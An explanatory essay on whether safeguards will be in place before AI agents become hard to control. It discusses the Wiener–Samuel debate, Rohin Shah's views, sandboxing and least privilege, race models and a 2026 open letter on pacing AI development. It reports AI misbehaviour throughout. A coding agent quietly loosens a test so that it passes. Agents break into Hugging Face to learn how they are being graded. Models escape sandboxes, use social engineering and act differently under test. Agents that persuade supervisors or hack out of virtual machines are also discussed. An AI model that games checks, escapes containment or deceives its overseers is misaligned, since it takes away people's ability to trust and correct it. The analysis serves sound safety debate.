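# Whether developers and institutions will build safeguards before AI agents become hard to control

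## What is being predicted, and where the dispute began

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on computers or the world with little supervision. Companies sell agents that write software, and AI developers use agents in their own research. People who study or build these systems disagree about whether safeguards will be good enough by the time agents become hard to correct or stop. Some expect programmers and companies to fix the problems as they come up. Others expect this only if governments impose rules or something slows the technology down, and a third group thinks people may lose control first. Most of this dispute already appears in an exchange in the journal *Science* in 1960, long before such agents existed.

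### One agent, and the terms

OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a product guide from a firm that makes software for managing coding agents, opens with an example. A programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether a larger one behaves as it should. The agent finds the relevant code, changes a function, runs the test and reports success. The programmer has to read through the changes to discover that the agent also loosened the check that had caught the bug.

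A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by an agent. In the example, it could be training that makes the agent less likely to weaken tests, a lock on the test files, a company rule that a person reads every change, or a law that requires such a rule. Control is the practical ability of people to notice what an AI system is doing and to correct, restrict or stop it. The programmer has control because the bad edit is visible and takes a minute to undo. If nobody reads the changes, people lose much of that control, even though they can still switch the agent off.

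Safeguards are adequate when people can still detect and correct an agent's serious failures at its current level of ability. Reading every change may be adequate for one agent that makes ten edits a day, but it is unworkable for five hundred agents that work around the clock, some of them on the software that records what agents do. The window for control is the period in which people can still put adequate safeguards in place or undo their mistakes.

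Agents at the end of 2026 are somewhere between those two pictures. OpenAI has estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development", while top researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

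### Two dates

The question is how likely adequate safeguards are to be in use before AI agents become hard to control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring expert review of the evidence, made much the same comparison in February 2026. In a statement that appears in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he called the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge.

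It helps to distinguish the date when agents become hard to control from the date when safeguards are ready, because people can make the same forecast for unrelated reasons. One person may expect safeguards to arrive in time, even if they develop slowly, because agents will stay easy to stop for thirty years. Another may expect dangerous agents in three years but good safeguards in two. Different evidence would change each person's mind.

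Neither date is precise. Because adequacy depends on what agents can do, a company can have adequate safeguards in March and inadequate ones in October without having removed any of them. OpenAI's figures show how much can change between those two months. Safeguards therefore have to keep pace with agents' abilities after they are introduced. The date when agents become hard to control is also imprecise, since people may lose control of one developer's agents but not another's, or keep a working off switch that they can no longer afford to use because the business depends on the agent.

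### Four claims inside the forecast

For safeguards to arrive in time, four things have to be true, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

- **People notice the failures.** In the coding example this fails if nobody opens the list of changes. Developers test models before release partly to catch such things. But tests do not always predict behaviour in real use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of Bengio's report. The release that AAP carried gives one reason: models can behave differently when they are under test. The agent incidents of 2026 bear mostly on this claim.
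- **Somebody finds a fix.** A company may see exactly what went wrong and have no remedy that leaves the agent useful. No combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes in its account of the same review. Agents make this worse, because their autonomy leaves people less chance to step in before the harm.
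- **Developers apply the fix.** Reading every change costs time, and a team with a deadline may stop doing it. Many AI companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, as CADE reports, but publishing a framework and following it are different acts.
- **Everyone who matters applies it.** This means everyone whose agents could do serious damage, including the developer who cares least. Only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law.

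Someone can think each of the four claims is likely and still doubt the forecast as a whole. A person who is 80% confident of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The claims are probably not independent, though. One frightening failure could push developers and governments to act together, which would make the forecast more likely to come true. Commercial pressure to move quickly could lower the odds by weakening both testing and repair.

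### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces warnings about machines from the writer Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing in 1951 to Wiener, and then to I. J. Good, who in 1966 added the danger of machines that rapidly improve themselves. Wiener's important contribution to the question of whether safeguards will come in time was an argument about speed.

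Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Understanding therefore has to develop in step with the machine's performance. Otherwise human slowness can nullify human control, as when a driver sees a wall but hits it before the brakes take effect.

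Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing program gives each possible move a score, a weighted sum of things like pieces gained and freedom to move, and then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops now and then to work out, from the record of past games, which weights would have best fitted the wins. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that these machines escape their maker's "completely effective control". That seems too strong, because a person who loses a game to a program can still switch it off.

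Wiener's argument about information is better. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to change the machine's course, and they need to know when to use it. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the body is, so the patient cannot stand. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can shut the factory down on any day, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

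Readers in 1960 had the grimmer case of nuclear war in mind. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how missiles were then replacing bombers. A president had two or three hours to recall bombers after sending them, but the decision to launch missiles took minutes and could not be reversed. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, it would have to learn from war games, and it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

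Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of this kind and lost to it, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Thinking otherwise, he wrote, means believing in magic or believing that human will is an illusion.

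*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long *Fortune* article, gives the reasoning behind this. Samuel said that the program beat him through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no technique people could not know. Wiener could have accepted all of that, since his whole complaint was about speed. Samuel's stronger argument was that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the intelligence it imitates. Programs might one day write other programs and even design better machines, but only after people had shown them how, and working out how would deepen people's own understanding. If that is right, Wiener's condition is met automatically, because nobody can build a machine that outpaces its builders' understanding.

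This was the real point of disagreement, and not all computer scientists agreed with Samuel. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, Oliver Selfridge had argued in 1955 that a program that could identify what mattered to a decision might decide well even where the programmer's understanding fell short.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had died too soon to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". That was a fair description of the twenty years since their exchange.

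### What is left of the two arguments

Developers now build an AI system by choosing the data, the design of a neural network and a way of scoring its output. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until the scores improve. The resulting system's behaviour follows rules that nobody wrote and that nobody can simply read off the numbers.

Samuel was still partly right. The agent that loosened the test needed no magic and no will of its own. People had asked for a passing test, in training or in the instruction, and it produced one. His view also keeps responsibility with the people who choose the training and hand over the files. But it doesn't follow that people understand what they put into a machine. Samuel had seen where his argument might fail. Burck records that he allowed one apparent exception, brain-like machines that learn by strengthening their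 own connections after successful responses, as an early device called the Perceptron did. Samuel thought that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy, but neural networks developed from the Perceptron's method, and their builders got this far without first working out how the brain thinks.

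Samuel added that people's control over a mechanical brain would grow to the extent that their understanding grew, which is very close to Wiener's condition. Samuel assumed that people would gain this understanding by building the machine, but developers don't gain it by building trained systems.

Wiener's argument about timing still applies because it does not depend on how engineers build the machine. His remedy is harder to apply now. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which has a preface from August 1963, he told designers to foresee every step of a goal-seeking machine's process, instead of looking ahead a certain distance and dealing with new difficulties as they arise. He thought failsafe devices were useful against dangers that people already understand and of very little value against the rest. Nobody can foresee every step of a trained agent's work, and developers release a system, watch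 it and patch it, as Wiener warned against. They have not lost control by doing this so far, but that is weak evidence about agents much more capable than today's.

Wiener was also less fatalistic than his critics suggested. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called a robot takeover science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine. On that view, when agents become hard to control depends partly on how much people choose to hand over to them.

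### The positions today

Early versions of today's optimism were in print by 1964. Burck took the warnings themselves as evidence that people would heed them, and thought any company that left its judgement to a computer would lose out to competitors. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that the technology was like a river, which nobody could stop, and that people should build dams to control the flow.

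Those who now expect developers to fix problems as they appear argue that companies lose money and customers when their systems fail, so they will make repairs without being ordered to. Those who say safeguards need rules or extra time think the fixes are achievable, but doubt that competing companies will all apply them unless the law requires it or pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities, gives safeguards time to catch up. Those who think control may be lost before safeguards are in place doubt that people will notice and understand the decisive failures in time to correct them.

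## The case that developers will fix problems as they appear

Rohin Shah has argued for this view both from outside and from inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. In August 2019 he was a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. That estimate assumed no further help from longtermists, people who put great weight on the far future and who did much of the early work on AI risk. By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can do, and alignment means getting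 AI systems to pursue what people intend.

He argued in 2019 that AI capabilities would grow gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail disastrously. Researchers would notice the small failures and fix the causes instead of hiding the symptoms. Developers would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

### What the 90% covers

Shah's 90% figure covers only the risk of extinction from AI systems that pursue goals other than people's own. He also called it "totally possible" that people will slowly hand the economy over to AI systems until they have little say in it. They would then have lost control even if nobody had died. So someone could accept the 90% figure and still expect safeguards to come too late.

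In his scenario, the AI safety field disappears, but its results remain, and so do the conscientious researchers in the rest of AI. He was also unsure of the figure. He started at "80 to 90%" and said that 90 felt way too confident, though it was still what he felt.

The argument depends mostly on AI progress being gradual. If a system went from below human level to far smarter than any human within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, maybe more. His total risk estimate of 10% therefore implies that he thought such a jump unlikely. Even if gradual progress carried no risk, the chance of a sudden jump could be at most about one in seven (0.10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.14). A reader who accepts the rest of his reasoning but thinks a sudden jump is as likely as not would put the risk at 35% or more. Shah trusted the 70% even less than his other guesses, so the arithmetic mostly shows how much his estimate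 depends on progress being gradual.

### Whether small failures come first

In 2019 Shah found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, since people would switch off a system that didn't try to hide its plans. He said he would be very surprised if nobody had first caught an AI system deceiving people about something smaller. His interviewers suggested that developers might mistake early deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah thought a system hiding information would look strange enough for someone to investigate, but admitted he had no particular argument against the possibility.

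Shah also expected powerful systems to become easier to understand, because they would learn concepts like the ones people use. By 2025 he had a more specific reason to think people could see what models were doing. Models now do hard tasks by writing out intermediate steps that people can read. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Shah guessed that reading these steps would remain useful for four or five years. Many of his colleagues in the field expect a shorter period, but even on his estimate, developers may lose one of the main ways of noticing failures.

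Shah still believed in 2025 that AI progress is fairly smooth and that developers will see many problems in advance. He clarified that "smooth" means capabilities grow steadily with the computing power and labour that go into them. Progress could still become very fast if AI systems supply much of that labour, and he had already said in 2019 that gradual need not mean slow. Gradual progress is reassuring because it gives people time to correct problems, but they would have little time if the acceleration took only a few months. Shah expected it to take years, because the first AI systems able to replace researchers would probably be expensive to run.

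He also distinguished between a model's abilities and its inclination to misbehave, which weakens the forecast a little. Developers can predict the next model's abilities fairly well from the last one's, but small changes late in training can greatly change its inclination to misbehave. The last model's good behavior is therefore less reliable evidence that the next one will behave well.

The hardest part of this argument concerns the point at which AI systems become powerful enough to take over. Shah told 80,000 Hours that safeguards developed on weaker systems have to keep working past that point, and that a system that knew where it was might behave well until then. His answer was that developers can study the underlying problems beforehand, such as how to check work that people struggle to follow. This is reasonable, but more modest than his claim in 2019 that he could not think of evidence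 that would persuade him an AI system might turn on people without trying to deceive them earlier. He also gave little weight to the good behaviour of current models, because the conditions that had worried him did not yet exist.

Other researchers think the transition will be less smooth. One of them, the head of a new safety nonprofit called Resolution, told Reed in a June 2026 interview that he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thought the leading companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

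The incidents of 2026 are the best test so far of whether small failures come before large ones. In the most prominent incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see this as evidence that problems emerge gradually, noting that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

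The incident also fits a prediction of Shah's. He had argued that because developers train models on tasks lasting days or weeks, models would naturally learn to get a high score by any available means, rather than to plan for power over years. Agents that break into a company to learn about their own grading look a lot like that. But a real break-in is a serious failure, even if the agents were only pursuing a high score. And the incidents can show only that clumsy agents leave traces, so they provide little evidence about agents skilled enough to leave none.

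Shah said he would take misalignment much more seriously if an audit caught an AI system planting a security hole so that it could later copy itself out of the company, and he thought many others would too. He was not sure that anyone would ever find this.

### Whether developers repair causes

Shah was fairly confident in 2019 that several people would disagree with him about this. They expected companies to patch the visible fault, release the system again and hope the patch was enough. Shah gave fairness as an example to support his view. Someone had noticed that AI systems often treated groups of people unfairly, and "now there's just a ton of research into fairness". Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

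The example is good evidence that researchers respond to visible problems, but weaker evidence that they fix them, since a large body of research on fairness does not mean that products are fair. It also depends on the failure being tolerable while people work on it. An unfair classifier does not get harder to fix because a bank is using it, but an agent that works against its supervisors might become harder to fix once it is in use.

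Some Google DeepMind research addresses the causes of such problems. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for the final result, it can learn to write easy tests, and the person checking may never notice. Shah described a method that scores the two steps separately. The agent's reward for the tests depends only on how good they look as tests, so it gains nothing by making them easy. This removes the incentive to cheat even when nobody can detect the cheating, but it also discourages brilliant moves whose value the overseer can't see. Shah thought companies might plausibly adopt the method, but he was speculating about how well it would work in frontier models.

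Fixes are less encouraging once a product is in use. Changing the model is slow because each change can disrupt dozens of other things the product has to do, so Google DeepMind mostly responds to problems with filters outside the model. A filter can stop a harmful answer but leaves the model's tendency to give it in place. This is fairly close to the patching that Shah had expected researchers to avoid, although he would say that companies do care and can only do a few things for safety at a time.

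Small failures can also teach people the wrong lesson. When an organisation breaks a safety rule and nothing terrible happens, the violation slowly becomes normal. Others have used this idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted by the programmer Willison, has applied it to AI. Companies likewise let AI systems take consequential actions based on unreliable output, and most of the time it goes well. Shah's argument needs failures that are bad enough to alarm people but mild enough to survive, and it isn't obvious that most will be.

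When AI Impacts asked what might change his mind, Shah said he could learn from historical studies of how people handled new technologies, or from studies of how AI researchers deal with problems. There is now some evidence of the second kind. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had started out at least as optimistic as Shah, wrote in September 2026 that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

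### Whether a shared danger makes developers careful

In 2019 one of Shah's interviewers suggested that competition would push companies to build more powerful AI in spite of safety failures. Shah was doubtful because, while a country that starts a nuclear war hopes to hurt the other side, a company that causes extinction dies too. He also saw no point at which a competitor could say it had won, since capabilities keep improving and one competitor is just somewhat ahead of another. Even if the United States and China believed that the first to build AGI would win everything, he thought the prospect of extinction would make them take fewer risks.

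This works only on people who believe the danger is real. A developer who puts the risk at one in ten thousand will accept it for a modest gain, and its competitors will share the consequences if that estimate is wrong. Shah himself told 80,000 Hours that the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause was that people don't agree AI will take over. He had also seen Google DeepMind survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, and all but about one named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. That is some reassurance, since concern seems to rise as the technology gets stronger, but it may not rise fast enough.

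Developers also have less self-interest in preventing harms short of extinction, because those harms can fall on other people. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would make developers pay for part of that harm.

Shah thinks AI companies still need outside pressure, even if they have good sense. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said he would generally favour slowing AI progress worldwide if somebody could enforce it. He also believed that nobody had a compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. In 2025 he was sceptical of published promises and of rules that try to specify everything in advance, but he wanted expert outside auditors with good access to the companies.

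### Supervising agents like employees

Even if nobody manages to train reliably well-behaved agents, people might still keep agents under control by supervising them well. The journalist Timothy Lee argued this in mid-2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. Lee pointed out that people have always delegated work to others who might be careless or dishonest, and have developed many ways to limit the damage.

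At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked Lee's permission before running risky commands. This failed because he often didn't understand the request, got tired of answering and gave blanket approval. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had warned about this problem in 2024. Checking every action slows the agent down, so competition may force organisations to stop checking.

He thought the answer was to restrict where an agent can act, so that nobody has to approve each step. Claude Code could only reach files in the folder where it was working. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further and gave each copy of the agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from everything else. Security engineers call this least privilege, giving a worker access only to what the job requires. It is hard to apply strictly to employees because they do many different things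 in a week. A company can apply it more easily to agents by creating a new copy for each task, giving it only the files for that task, and deleting it if the result is bad.

The agent's work still has to leave the virtual machine at some point. Software companies already have procedures for this. They keep a record of every change so they can reverse it, run automatic tests, and have an experienced programmer review the code. Then they might release the code to one percent of users before everyone else. Lee expected agents to make some of this easier, for example by writing more tests, and to leave programmers more time for review.

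He thought the same pattern would hold outside software, because people usually review important proposals before acting on them. An agent may one day design a factory in five minutes, but the factory will still take months to build, so a week of review adds little to the total time. The chief executive may also realise on seeing the plans that she forgot to mention something important, which the agent could not have supplied however intelligent it was. Banks and hospitals could already move faster if they dropped some of their checks, but they mostly choose not to.

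Lee's argument shows, I think convincingly, that organisations do not have to choose between approving every command and giving agents a free hand.

The argument is less convincing for the organisations that matter most. Banks and hospitals are cautious, but they don't build frontier models. Much of AI research also takes place in software, which doesn't need months of construction that would give people time for an unhurried review.

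The incidents of 2026 tested the separate work areas directly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes several cases in which models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the incident is stronger evidence against OpenAI's use of those methods than against the methods themselves. Lee had allowed that some organisations would supervise their agents badly, but these failures came from companies that know the agents better than almost anyone, which is awkward for his argument.

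Frontier developers plan to use the same ideas. Shah said that Google DeepMind wants to treat its agents as possibly hostile insiders. Each agent would have an identity separate from that of the employee who started it, and would have to justify every permission it requested. A monitor would report suspicious behaviour to a person. Shah said this work was at a very early stage.

### The analogy with ordinary engineering

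This case rests on the expectation that AI will become safe in the way other machines did. The psychologist Steven Pinker made an earlier version of the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made another, comparing AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable through long refinement. Shah made the point briefly in 2023, saying he was a little more optimistic partly because planes don't crash.

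The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic without new breakthroughs, rejects the comparison. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* emphasises that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Nobody can calculate an agent's behaviour the way an aircraft engineer can calculate why a wing will hold.

Self-driving cars suggest that a company can make a trained system reliable even though it can't read the system's rules. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) recounts how Waymo spent more than a decade on its driverless taxis. Waymo started with safety drivers in a small area of suburban Phoenix, with new roads and sunny weather, and used the experience to train better models. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers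 on the same roads.

But Waymo expanded as its cars became reliable, and Skorburg notes that companies release language-model agents in nearly the opposite way, with broad abilities and poor reliability. He thinks this unreliability protects people from a takeover for now, though not indefinitely. Better release practices also wouldn't change the fact that some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, whereas there is no reason to expect a self-driving taxi to drive more carefully in a test.

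Narayanan and Kapoor expanded the engineering view into a general account of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they considered "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They saw AI as a tool that people can and should control, and thought this would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says they expected controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists their proposed methods, including audits, monitoring, least privilege and circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong.

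Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden threshold. The guide to their essays, *at a glance*, lists one from May 2025 arguing that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. Another argues that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, so they would presumably object to basing policy on Shah's 90%.

Their newest statement, from September 2026, is more conditional. They still think that control is a better investment than alignment, and that the year's incidents are mainly a security problem. But they now call the control of agents an unsolved problem rather than a matter of applying old methods, and say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with adequate investment. They want better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They had paid too little attention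 to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They remain "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, given the right investments and policies, which puts them quite close to people who say that safeguards need rules.

### Agents that can beat their supervisors

A reader of Lee's article objected that a virtual machine contains an agent only if the agent can't hack its way out, and that human approval helps only if the agent can't talk people into approving. The agent doesn't have to lie to win approval, because its supervisors may stop reading its plans carefully after a thousand in a row turn out well.

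Lee had addressed this in one sentence at the end, saying that he didn't "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence". A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in an AI system's intelligence, and a superintelligence is a system far more capable than people. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, defends a similar premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that AI systems will work it out by improving themselves, calling it a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

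He may be right, but not knowing how to build something is weaker evidence in AI than in most engineering, because developers have already produced abilities that they could not have programmed by hand and cannot fully explain.

The absence of superintelligence is also not enough to support Lee's argument. To escape from a virtual machine, an agent only has to be better at breaking software than the people who secured that machine. AI abilities are uneven, and Kapoor and Narayanan say hacking surprised them because they had underplayed this. Agents could therefore defeat some of Lee's safeguards while they are still poor at running a business or planning a takeover. Other safeguards would last longer. For example, a company can still reverse a change it has on record, as long as the agent can't alter the record.

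Shah's case does not depend on Lee's premise. He expects AI systems to speed up their own development eventually, and thinks there is a decent chance this will start once they can automate most AI research. He also disagrees with judging safety methods by whether they could contain a superintelligence. In 2019 he suggested working out how to handle systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans, then asking those systems to help with what comes next. In 2025 he said that Google DeepMind plans between three months and five years ahead, and might slow down or pause if it found itself unprepared.

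This answers the objection better than disbelief in superintelligence does, but it requires more of developers. They have to get the safeguards right for each generation of systems before relying on those systems to help build the next, and they have to be willing to stop when they haven't.

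## The case that safeguards need rules and extra time

People who hold this view can accept most of what Shah says about engineering. They think researchers can find adequate safeguards and that companies would mostly like to use them. But they doubt that a company will pause development to finish its safeguards while its competitors continue.

A developer that holds back a model for three months bears the whole cost of the delay in lost sales and customers. Much of the damage from releasing a harmful model, however, might fall on others, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. So a company that weighs only its own losses will take less care than the public would want, even if it judges the danger correctly. The delay may also achieve little, because a less careful competitor can release a similar model in the meantime.

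Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. That may be too bleak, because companies can evidently stop for a few weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, and Anthropic later delayed a training run without an incident prompting it. Stopping for longer is harder, because a company that slows down alone has only until its rivals catch up, and leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

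### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

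Unlike a single cautious builder, the teams also mind losing. The model represents how much they mind with a number called enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds a working AI, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as the disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 both start with care of 0.9. Neither knows its own ability or the other's, and any ability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If one team cuts its care by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to that team, because its AI works nine times in ten, so it gains about 0.009. But its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to fail in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The team comes out ahead by cutting care, and so does the other team, so both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss. That happens at a care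 level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

With complete safety, each team would have had a 50% chance of building a working AI, but the race has reduced that to 25%. A rule that held both teams to complete safety would restore the 50% chance. It would need enforcement, though, because either team could still gain by cheating slightly.

In general, when teams don't know anyone's ability, care settles at µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity and µ is the range of possible abilities, which was 1 in the example. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it falls to zero.

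That zero risk disappears if each team learns its own ability. The same formulas then put the risk at about 56%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when nobody knows who is ahead. This weakens the case for having companies publish more, but the harm in the model comes from information about ability. Inspectors' reports on precautions would not obviously do the same harm.

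The model partially answers Shah, who argued that a shared danger would make developers careful. The teams in the model know the risks exactly and would suffer the disaster themselves, yet they still cut corners. How many they cut depends on the enmity between them, and it is hard to believe that one Californian company sees another's success as being as bad as a catastrophe. Rival governments might come closer to that. Shah also pointed out that the real race has no clear finishing line, while in the model the first team to finish takes everything. The 50% is therefore not an estimate of the actual risk, but the example shows that fear of disaster may not be enough to keep people careful.

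The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks the situation may be easier than a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. In his example, the chance of extinction is 10% if neither rushes, 50% if only your country rushes, and 60% if the other country builds it first. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if it is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a hare if he expects the other not to turn up.

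The two models are more compatible than they first appear. In the 2013 race model, a team that dropped every precaution against a completely safe competitor would win, but it would then certainly cause the disaster and ruin itself. If it dropped only a fifth of its precautions, its chance of building a working AI would rise from 50% to about 54%. So an agreement not to rush might hold with little enforcement, but an agreement to run every test needs someone to check compliance.

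Carlsmith adds that neither game describes a competitor who thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a competitor will rush no matter what others do and would refuse an agreement to slow down. That possibility is a large part of the case for law.

### Asking for the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control the results. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to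 develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the letter's list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, seems to have signed.

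Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior people at competing companies worry about speed, but weaker evidence about their colleagues, most of whom did not sign.

Asking for the option to slow AI down is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, because supporters do not have to believe that the danger already outweighs the benefits of going faster. They only have to think that it might one day, and that the tools needed for a slowdown would take too long to build in an emergency. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described them as tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

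The wording let people with very different views sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, thought people might urgently want an indefinite ban. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball later explained that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

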